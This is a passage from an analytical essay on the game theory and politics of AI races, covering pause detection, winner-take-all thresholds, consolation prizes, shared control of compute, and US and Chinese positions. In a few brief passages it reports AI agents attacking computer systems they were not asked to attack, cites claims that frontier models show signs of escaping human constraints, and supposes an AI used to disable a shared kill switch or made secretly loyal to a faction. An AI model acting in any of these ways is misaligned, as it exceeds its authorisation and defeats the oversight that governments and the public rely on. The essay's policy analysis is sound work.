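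If a unit of time is a year, racing for ever could sustain itself only if news took at least 15 years on average to arrive. Lowering the danger to 0.55, just above α, reduces this only to six years. In this example at least, slow news alone is unlikely to keep two rational firms racing, because stopping together is worth so much more to them than racing.

In the model, news that a rival has stopped is always true, but a real government would have to check that no hidden data centre was still running. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A search by Epoch AI that targeted only large sites located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the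 companies that own them, but this doesn't show where the chips are or what they are used for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

### When the rival might never stop

Rational firms may also fail to stop because each doubts that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is rational with some probability and is otherwise a "crazy type" that races forever, and that neither firm can tell which type it faces. A "crazy type" could be a sane developer that thinks the danger is imaginary.

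The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. With the same numbers as before and an average delay of 2, there are three zones of trust:

- Below 8.7%, both firms race for ever in every equilibrium.
- Between 8.7% and 17%, rational firms may stop at once or race for ever, and either is an equilibrium.
- Above 17%, racing for ever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms might still do so by chance, but at 50% trust the probability is at most about 4%.

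As detection gets faster, a joint stop can become harder to achieve before it becomes easier, because the firms can stop in two ways. If they are to stop simultaneously, each is tempted to keep racing until it sees the other stop. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting, so simultaneous stopping is harder to sustain. If one firm instead stops first and hopes the other follows, faster detection helps, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

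The next table shows what happens to two firms that each think the other is 8.3% likely to be rational.

| Average delay | Both always race below | Permanent racing not an equilibrium above | Result at 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30% | Stopping and racing are both possible |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17% | Both race for ever |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | Both race for ever |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% | Permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium |

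Cutting the delay from 4 to 2 removes the firms' only chance of stopping. They get another chance when the delay falls below about 0.56, though just above that threshold the probability that two rational firms race for ever could still be as high as about 90%.

As in Katzke and Futerman's example, firms need little trust in each other because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. If the danger is 0.55 instead of 1 and the average delay is 4, the boundaries rise from 6.9% and 30% to 53% and 72%. Firms that think the danger is barely serious enough to justify stopping therefore need far more confidence in each other.

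Trust also doesn't make the world safe unless it is justified. If each firm really has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one will never stop, and one is enough to cause the disaster.

### What changes if a firm can start again

Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is irreversible because a firm would find it too costly to rebuild its teams and equipment. This makes a stop easy to trust, since a firm that stops can't secretly resume later. But it also makes stopping first more dangerous, because the firm can't rejoin the race if its rival continues. A pause in AI development would probably be easier to reverse, because the chips and researchers would still be there.

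*Cooperating against Catastrophe* drops the assumption. Its firms can pause and resume, and the threat of renewed racing helps to keep both at a safe pace. Secrecy weakens that threat, because a firm that hides its new models until it deploys them can build up a lead before its rival reacts. With the values used earlier for that model (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5) and a discount rate of 3, a safe pace survives a hidden period of up to 0.09 units of time when the risk is 0.6, 0.27 when it is 0.75 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. One unit is the time a racing firm takes to advance by one level. When the risk is at least 1, a safe pace can survive a hidden period of any length.

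Detection may also have to get faster as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a reversible pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, because it gets most of its early progress from the leader's discoveries and a paused leader makes no new ones. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating in month 24 could catch up in 5.7 months, leaving the leader less than half as long to notice and respond.

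Closer monitoring can make up for the lost time, but eventually it costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months, when the time needed to catch up has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than either of these. The exact lengths depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, but any reversible pause has this problem if computing power keeps growing.

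Countries that start level have even less time to catch cheating, because the one that cheats moves ahead immediately. Gan finds that a pause between them can hold only if a cheating country would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive advantage. If a lead of a few weeks were enough, no monitoring that both would accept could catch cheating in time.

### If one step wins everything

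A winner-take-all threshold would break the argument for the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh assume that profits change smoothly, so a small step brings a small gain. They also assume that once the next step isn't worth taking against a rival that stands still, no later step is either. If one level of capability brought total victory, every step towards it might seem not worth the risk on its own, yet taking all of them could still be worth it.

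Suppose two firms have stopped just short of such a threshold, and each has half of a market worth 100. If either could restart and take the whole market by crossing alone, it would gain by doing so whenever the chance of disaster on the way was below 50%. If it valued control of the world at 1,000, it would go ahead at any chance below 95%. A firm that is still racing when its rival stops has the same incentive, so the first to stop can't count on the other to follow. The profits it kept wouldn't compensate it either, because it would lose them when the rival crossed.

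The firms could still stop further from the threshold, where the remaining danger is too great for either to continue alone. But as they approach the threshold, less of the danger lies ahead and the temptation to keep racing grows. A stop would therefore be easier to sustain early in the race. By contrast, when profits change smoothly, firms become more willing to stop as the danger increases.

The model works better if nobody knows where the threshold is, because the chance of victory is then spread over many steps. Suppose a firm thinks it has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in each unit of progress, and values victory at 20 times what it already has. This adds 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 to its expected rate of gain from continuing. In the market-share example with γ at 1, that rate rises from 0.8 to 2.7, and the ceiling rises from 3.5 to 6.5. The firms would act on this belief even if no threshold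 existed, and the chance of disaster by the time they reached the ceiling would then be 99.8%.

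## What could be offered to the loser, and could the winner be held to it?

If a single step in AI brings total victory, a developer that stops short of it keeps only what the winner allows, so any consolation prize has to come from the winner. The prize can slow the race only if the loser wants it and believes the winner will deliver it.

### Why a small share might be enough

Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Economists often represent this by measuring value as the natural logarithm of wealth, which makes every doubling equally valuable. Suppose a player has 1 unit of wealth and the winner of a race will gain 10,000. If the loser keeps its 1 unit, an even chance of winning is worth

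½ × ln(10,001) + ½ × ln(1) = 4.61

A guaranteed 1% of the prize would raise the player's wealth to 101, and ln(101) is 4.62. The player should therefore be about as happy with 1% for certain as with an even chance of the whole prize. If value is proportional to wealth instead, the even chance is worth 5,000, and the player would need a guaranteed 50% of the prize to be as happy.

In the race models, the second prize often has to be worth between 50% and 90% of the first. The table shows what share of the 10,000 the loser would have to receive.

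| Value of the second prize, compared with winning | Share needed if value is logarithmic | Share needed if value is linear |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 75% | 10% | 75% |
| 90% | 40% | 90% |

A small share is enough only when the prize is much larger than what the player already has. A player that starts with 1,000 units needs 23% of the prize to give up an even chance of winning. A player that starts with 1 unit and would lose 99% of it in defeat should settle for less than 0.1% of the prize, as long as it also keeps what it has. For such a player, a guarantee that the winner won't take what it already has may matter more than a share of the prize.

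Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that someone with 10 solar systems could satisfy nearly every personal need as well as someone with 1,000 galaxies. If one owner of 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1% of them, everybody alive could have 10 solar systems. (That 0.1% is one galaxy, and 100 billion stars divided among 8 billion people is about 12 each.) But Bostrom doubts that this prospect would calm anyone in the run-up to superintelligence, because it may not seem real enough.

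### Why states may want more

Governments may be closer to the linear case, because much of what they value is relative. A 1% share would make a country a hundred times richer than it is today, but its rival would be about a hundred times richer than that and could spend the difference on weapons. Only one country can be first, and two governments with opposed ideologies can't both write the rules for the world. Both can be safe from conquest only if neither can conquer the other, and a decisive strategic advantage gives the winner that ability.

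The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), doubted that stakes are often indivisible, since states can usually make up for a loss on one issue with a payment on another. Such payments help if a government cares about several things. Suppose it gives equal weight to its wealth, valued logarithmically, and to its share of world power, and power is divided in the same way as wealth. It would then value about 18% of the prize as much as an even chance of winning all of it. This is far more than 1%, but a winner could still give up that much.

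### What companies have promised

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest these rates as an illustration:

| Annual profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
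| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits of 2% of world output would give away about 10% of them, and one with profits of 50% of world output would give away 44%. In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488 billion for that year. The small payments in the second band would get a company used to paying and help show a court that the company meant to be bound.

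The money would go to charitable causes such as supporting people who lose their jobs to AI. Rival companies would get nothing directly, so the clause is a consolation prize for them only if they like the causes. Bova and colleagues add this to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how a company regards those gifts, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

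(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

The next table applies this to a leader that is 0.2 ahead in a winner-take-all race, with d at 0.3.

| Share pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 66% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 85.1% | 0% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The leader does best by pledging 85.1% of the prize, the smallest share that makes the race completely safe. Giving up that much is worthwhile because, without the clause, the leader had only a one-in-five chance of collecting anything.

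Companies may be willing to sign before they know who is ahead. With two companies, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, both gain from pledging everything if d is below about 0.42. With five companies, the limit rises to 0.67, so they would sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the money than give it to these causes. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, to stop companies from free-riding.

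No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that signing would become less attractive as windfall profits became more likely. They cited as a precedent OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure, which limited investors' returns and left the excess to a nonprofit. OpenAI replaced that structure with ordinary shares in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion after the change. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

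OpenAI made a different promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter leaves the details to later agreements and doesn't mention what OpenAI would get in return.

Here the loser makes the promise and the winner benefits. In the example above, a leader that was sure its rival would drop out could choose complete safety instead of accepting an 80% chance of disaster. But OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was both ahead and careful, and a competitive company has a strong incentive to doubt both. Bostrom adds that a commitment to step aside makes it harder for a company to sell its shares to the public.

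It is now unclear whether the promise still stands. Desmarais reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026) that the company's new statement of principles does not mention stepping aside. In that statement, *Our principles* (2026), Altman expects only "periods" in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before going further. The charter containing the promise was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to plan around it.

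### What a winning coalition could offer

The best-known offer to rival states is the "entente" that Amodei described in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, protect its chip supply and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until even they would do better to stop competing and take the benefits than to fight a stronger opponent.

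The essay gives no figure for the benefits, and the strongest rival would receive them last, after it had lost its chance of winning. If that rival can get the same deal whenever it gives up, it has little reason to slow down while it can still win. An offer that shrank with each year of racing would deter racing better, but a government that made one might have trouble refusing a late surrender.

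Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the entente strategy is against American interests whatever one thinks of China, because the coalition would probably build AGI before anyone knew how to control it. In that case there would be no benefits to share. But his objection is to racing, and a coalition could offer to share benefits without racing.

By 2026, the plan for denying rivals access was more specific than the plan for sharing benefits. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an essay from that June in which Amodei calls for democracies to share supply chains, deny adversaries access and tighten controls on chip exports. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to distribute. Anthropic's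 *2028 AI leadership* argues for locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and adds that this lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. A Chinese official might see it more as the start of a defeat.

Some proposals for international benefit-sharing would give rivals something before AGI arrives, while they can still respond if the benefits stop. A coalition could compensate its members for the cost of obeying common safety rules. The United States could also give competitors narrow AI systems that are more useful for defence than for attack, in return for commitments that let the United States slow down without losing its lead.

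### Owning part of the winner

Under Bostrom's "open global investment" model, people and governments worldwide would buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Rival states could buy them too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Shareholders would receive dividends if AGI paid off, and their shares could rise in value long before that.

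Shares are closer to insurance than to a gift, because a rival has to buy them, giving up some wealth now to get much more if the company wins. If China owned 20% of a company that won the whole 10,000, its stake would be worth 83% of the value of winning by the logarithmic measure and 20% by the linear one.

A share of the profits need not come with an equal share of the votes. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry 1 vote, some 10 and some 1,000. He suggests reserving shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and those with the most votes for a few key parties. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, a country that owned a fifth of all the shares, each with one vote, would receive 20% of the dividends but cast less than 2% of the votes. That would not reassure a government that wanted security rather than money.

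Rival companies could reduce the prize gap by exchanging shares. If two companies each gave the other 20% of their stock, a winner-take-all prize of 100 would become 80 for the winner and 20 for the loser. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when the lead is 0.2, this exchange would lower the danger only from 80% to 73%. Exchanging 40% would lower it to 40%.

Bostrom doesn't expect shareholding to make America's rivals give up their own projects at present, since the United States could still refuse to sell them advanced AI. Shareholding might make those projects smaller or less urgent. If the danger from misaligned AI became overwhelmingly clear, he thinks the prospect of a share might be enough to persuade rivals to step back.

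Bostrom calls his model "basically the status quo" and says he lacks high conviction in it. Anyone with access to the American stock market can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, though their founders keep control. The status quo lacks protection for foreigners' interests. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Using a model is different from owning shares, but the order showed how quickly a host government can change what foreigners receive.

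### Building it together

A joint project would go further and make the rivals partners. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund and run together. Another is Intelsat, the consortium of countries that built a global satellite network. Each country's vote depended largely on how much it invested in the system and how much it used it. The United States dominated Intelsat at first but gradually lost some of its power to other members.

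Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an Intelsat for AGI. Every country that provided more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board, with votes in proportion to its stake. Members would share both the profits and the decisions from the beginning. Most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

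A joint project without a monopoly could become just another competitor. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and built its own network, Intersputnik. Bostrom doubts that any project governments could agree on today would be large enough to leave other projects behind, and he thinks a multinational staff would make secrets hard to keep. He also points out that if the great powers became willing to close their own projects, they might accept simpler arrangements too. When he wrote in 2025, no international organization was running a frontier AI project.

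### Why the winner might not pay

All these offers face what Fearon called a commitment problem. War is costly, so there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to agree if one side is about to become much stronger, because that side can't bind itself to keep the bargain afterwards.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 a year. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and war would do each of them damage equal to 10 a year. Each therefore expects 40 a year from fighting, and both prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that. Next year one of them will cross a winner-take-all threshold, which will raise its chance of winning to 99%. The other will then expect 1 − 10 = −9 from fighting, so it would accept even a share of zero. The leader may sincerely promise 45 a year today, but next year it will have no need to keep that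 promise.

The leader could give the follower more in advance, but only up to a point. Even if it handed over the full 100 this year, the follower would get nothing in later years. In Fearon's model, a state losing power attacks when its coming loss is larger than present concessions can make up for.

The problem is worse for AI than for most bargains. A country that breaks a trade agreement has to worry about whether others will sign the next one, but the winner of an AI race might never need anyone's trust again. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the first project to build AGI might give power back, for instance by publishing its model or handing it to political leaders, but that this would be the project's own choice.

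Ukraine faced a weaker form of the problem. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union had left on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had operational control of the weapons, so it may have given up less than it seems, but other governments have surely noticed that the promise didn't protect it.

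One reason for optimism is that a winner that values wealth logarithmically would lose only about 0.1% of the value of winning by giving away 1% of the prize. The loser would gain about 460 times as much value as the winner lost, so the winner would share even if it cared about the loser only 1/400 as much as about itself. This works much less well for states that want power or rank, because they would demand a large share if they lost and be the most reluctant to give one if they won.

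Even slight doubt that the winner will pay makes disaster much more likely. In the Windfall Clause example, a pledge of 85.1% removed the danger. If both companies think a winner is only 90% likely to honour that pledge, the chance of disaster rises to 34%, and if they think it is 50% likely, the chance is 70%. Bova and colleagues find that companies seldom want to withdraw from a clause after learning who is ahead, but this result applies to companies still in the race. Once the leader has won safely, it is left with 0.74 if it pays and 1 if it keeps everything.

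O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful actors in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, giving the charities part-ownership of the company, and letting the charities use any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. These measures might work against a company that was only very rich, but they would do little against one that controlled the government. The Windfall Clause is therefore easiest to enforce if there is no winner-take-all threshold.

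### Ways to hold the winner to it

**Paying before the threshold** avoids the need for trust, but most of the prize doesn't exist yet. In the logarithmic example, the rival wants 100 units and the leader has 1. The leader could pay in chips or advanced models instead, but these would also help the rival overtake it. Defensive technology is better because it makes the rival safer without necessarily speeding up its AI development. The leader could also make a political concession, such as settling a territorial dispute, but the winner might later reverse that too.

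**Shared ownership** relies on the host country's courts and on people who would lose money if the government seized the company. Bostrom hopes that politicians and business leaders with shares would oppose a seizure, and compares them to the prominent local families that multinationals bring in as co-investors in countries with weak legal systems. Their opposition would matter in an ordinary political fight, but less so if the government had an AI that let it do without them.

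**Shared control of computing power** would give the loser a physical way to enforce the winner's promises. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the host broke its promises. He also describes a remote switch with several keys. For example, nine countries could each hold a key, and the data centres would keep running only while at least four of them sent a signed message. Any six countries could stop the machines by withholding their messages, but no single country could.

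China alone could not enforce its share under that rule, since it would need five other countries to help. Giving China its own veto would solve that problem, but would let it shut down the project whenever it wanted better terms. The switch would also have to cover every important data centre. A host could stop paying if it secretly built enough machines without the switch, or used its AI to disable the switch.

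**Keeping its deterrent** is the loser's most familiar protection. If a rival can still do enormous damage after losing the race, the winner has a reason to leave it independent and perhaps to deliver what it promised. The leader could agree not to build systems that would threaten the rival's deterrent, such as large missile defences or networks for tracking submarines. Inspectors could find thousands of interceptors more easily than a hidden algorithm, although they might miss a weapon nobody had thought of.

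A guaranteed second prize rules out a winner-take-all outcome, because the rival has to keep enough power to enforce the guarantee. As long as the rival can do so, the leader doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage. Offering the guarantee therefore means agreeing not to win completely. An ambitious racer would probably refuse, but a defensive one should find this acceptable.

**Joint control** is meant to keep any member from ever having sole possession of the decisive technology. There would still be a commitment problem within the project, because the country that hosts the machines could seize them, or a group of engineers could secretly make the AI loyal to themselves. Splitting the hardware, staff and keys among members would make a takeover harder, but it would also make the project somewhat slower and less secret. Of the four arrangements that rely on institutions or payments,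 this one gives a rival the most influence before the threshold, when influence is still useful, but it also requires the most agreement in advance.

### When a good second prize backfires

A generous consolation prize may attract developers that would otherwise have stayed out. Suppose the losers share a fund of 100 equally, and becoming a credible contender costs 10. New developers can then cover their costs from the fund alone as long as there are no more than ten losers.

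A better consolation prize can attract more contenders, which can cancel its benefit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with a maximum capability of 2 and every team's capability public, halving enmity in a winner-take-all race between two teams lowers the average chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. But if the prize that halves enmity also attracts three more teams, the chance is 45%, slightly higher than the original 42%.

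The Windfall Clause mostly avoids attracting new companies to the race because its payments go to good causes, and a company gains no more from those payments by entering. For the same reason, it is a weaker incentive for the companies already racing. A joint project with a legal monopoly can also keep newcomers out if its members can enforce that monopoly.

Paying rivals may also reward threats. If a country gets a larger share because it can sabotage data centres, other countries have a reason to learn to do the same. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors. The reactors were never finished, the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and in 2006 North Korea tested a bomb. Each side could say the other had broken the agreement, and other governments could see that a weapons programme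 had brought a poor country offers it would not otherwise have received.

One safeguard is to limit the consolation prize to developers that were already serious contenders on a fixed date, and to pay them only while inspectors can confirm that they have stopped. Newcomers would then have no reason to enter just to collect the prize, and threats would be less profitable. But a developer that missed the date would have no prize to lose, and might race harder than anyone else.

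## Do governments and companies act as though the first takes all?

The necessary size of a consolation prize depends on how much the racers value second place now. American leaders often talk as though second place were worth nothing, while Chinese officials seldom do. Both governments' actions fit ordinary rivalry at least as well as they fit a winner-take-all race.

### What American officials have said

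The Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025) on 23 July 2025. In the preface, Trump wrote that achieving and maintaining "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" was a national security imperative. That sounds like a decisive strategic advantage, but the government's web page for the plan describes a more modest prize: whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. A country that came second would have to adopt foreign standards and would sell less abroad, but it would still govern itself.

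Trump has since gone further. On 13 September 2026, two days after the heads of three AI companies asked the industry to slow down, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). On 29 September he said that there would be a winner and a loser, and "you're probably not going to have a second place", as IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He stated the winner-take-all belief plainly but didn't explain how the winner would win, so he may have been thinking of markets and prestige as much as control of the world.

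Some officials under President Biden held a more precise version of the winner-take-all view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The administration concluded that it had to stop China from building AGI first, and it tried to do so by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

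The first sweeping US chip export controls date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Keeping good chips from a rival's military would have been reason enough to impose them. But some of the people who laid the groundwork had thought about advanced AI for years, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Military concerns and concerns about advanced AI probably both motivated the controls, and nobody outside the administration can say which was decisive.

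### What the companies have said

Leaders of AI companies tend to describe a trust dilemma, saying they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if everyone joined it. Amodei said he would also prefer a slower pace, but that America's adversaries were building the same technology about as fast and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce.

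A month later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This argument depends only on there being a rival that will build the same thing anyway with worse precautions, not on a winner-take-all threshold.

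More than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). But one would expect companies in a prisoner's dilemma to ask for outside help.

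In September, Amodei (2026) explained why he now wanted to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI, he wrote, had been drastically speeding up AI research since about the summer. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

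*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the limit on Amodei's proposed slowdown as a rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Most estimates put the American lead at four to nine months, or perhaps close to a year counting unreleased models. Under this rule, American companies would use up their lead before they had that extra year or two, unless China slowed too or the lead grew.

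Amodei wants both to slow down and to protect the lead. To protect it, he supports limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These are also the measures most likely to persuade China that the slowdown is a trick. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

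### Whether a Chinese lead would be decisive

Amodei gave two reasons for thinking that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He said that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are careful to avoid, and that if China avoided disaster, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. The first reason is Tan's saviour premium, the belief that one's own AI is safer than a rival's, and it would apply even if the winner gained nothing. Only the second reason depends on a decisive advantage.

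Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics or the number of factories that use AI, and each may have a different leader. A lead matters only if it lets one side do something to the other, at scale, that the other can't counter, and if it lasts long enough to be used. A country with high benchmark scores still has to mine the minerals for its drones, build them and move them to the front.

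He also finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but assumes that the same systems will obey the Chinese government. Amodei could fairly answer that he fears both outcomes, but then he has to give each a probability. If China would probably lose control of its AI, the main danger of a Chinese lead is a shared catastrophe, and America would do better to help China with safety than to outrun it.

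The objection about drones and factories is weaker if robots can build the factories, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think they might. But industry would then matter as much as models. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. If those estimates are right, a few months' delay to its best models should harm the United States less than the essay implies.

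In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. Someone who cared only about winning, and thought the first to automate AI research would win everything, would not want such limits.

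### Who gains from the idea of a race

A paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues traces how American technology companies used the idea of a race with China to win contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. Transformer's article draws on the paper, which was then forthcoming.

American technology companies were citing competition with China well before Congress worried about superintelligence. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, while answering senators' questions about a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used fear of China to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. In January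 2025 its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything will get it done. A company can therefore invoke competition with China without believing that anyone will take over the world. When Zuckerberg did so in 2018, his argument relied only on the possibility that Chinese companies might sell more.

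But people can profit from a belief and still hold it. Transformer's article grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. The fund could give him a motive to exaggerate, but somebody who sincerely expected superintelligence soon would also invest this way. The investments don't show whether he believes in a decisive advantage either, because chipmakers' shares can rise a great deal even if nobody gains one.

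(Transformer has its own interest to declare, and does. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, used to be called Open Philanthropy and paid for some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking.)

Money alone could explain why the companies race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies competing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic in front and preparing to go public. Anthropic reportedly planned to tell investors that its potential market was worth over $30 trillion. A company that captured a tenth of that would take in over $3 trillion, even if it controlled nothing except its own products.

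Karpf's point also makes Amodei's call for a slowdown harder to interpret, since the leading company gains the most if everyone keeps their places. Support from the companies behind it is more surprising, because in the race models a laggard that expects the winner to take everything is the last to accept a slowdown. Alberto reports that Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the proposal, although he thinks their companies will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Their support suggests that they fear catastrophe more or value first place less than the laggards in those models, though a public endorsement commits them to very little.

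### What China seems to want

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date largely from that plan. The council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption, and calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government would not normally measure its progress by how many people and businesses use AI if it expected a single laboratory to determine the future.

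Chinese companies aim higher than the state's targets. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI a very plain idea. His impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If he is right, they could be working on technology that might produce a decisive advantage, without expecting it to do so. One exception is Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

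In *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, 青原's essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), warned on 16 November 2026 that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The warning was probably deliberate, because the journal's website kept it in a shortened version 11 days later, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

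Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But it is one sentence in a long essay, and jacquesthibs notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Some readers think the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) means something looser, like a burst of progress.

The rest of the essay is mostly about fairness. 青原 complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of venture capital in AI, that unnamed countries impose round after round of export controls, and that exclusive clubs bypass the United Nations. The essay never describes a finish line that one country will cross first. In terms of the models, 青原 rates the danger of catastrophe as high and says little about the prize gap, which is the combination most favourable to a joint slowdown.

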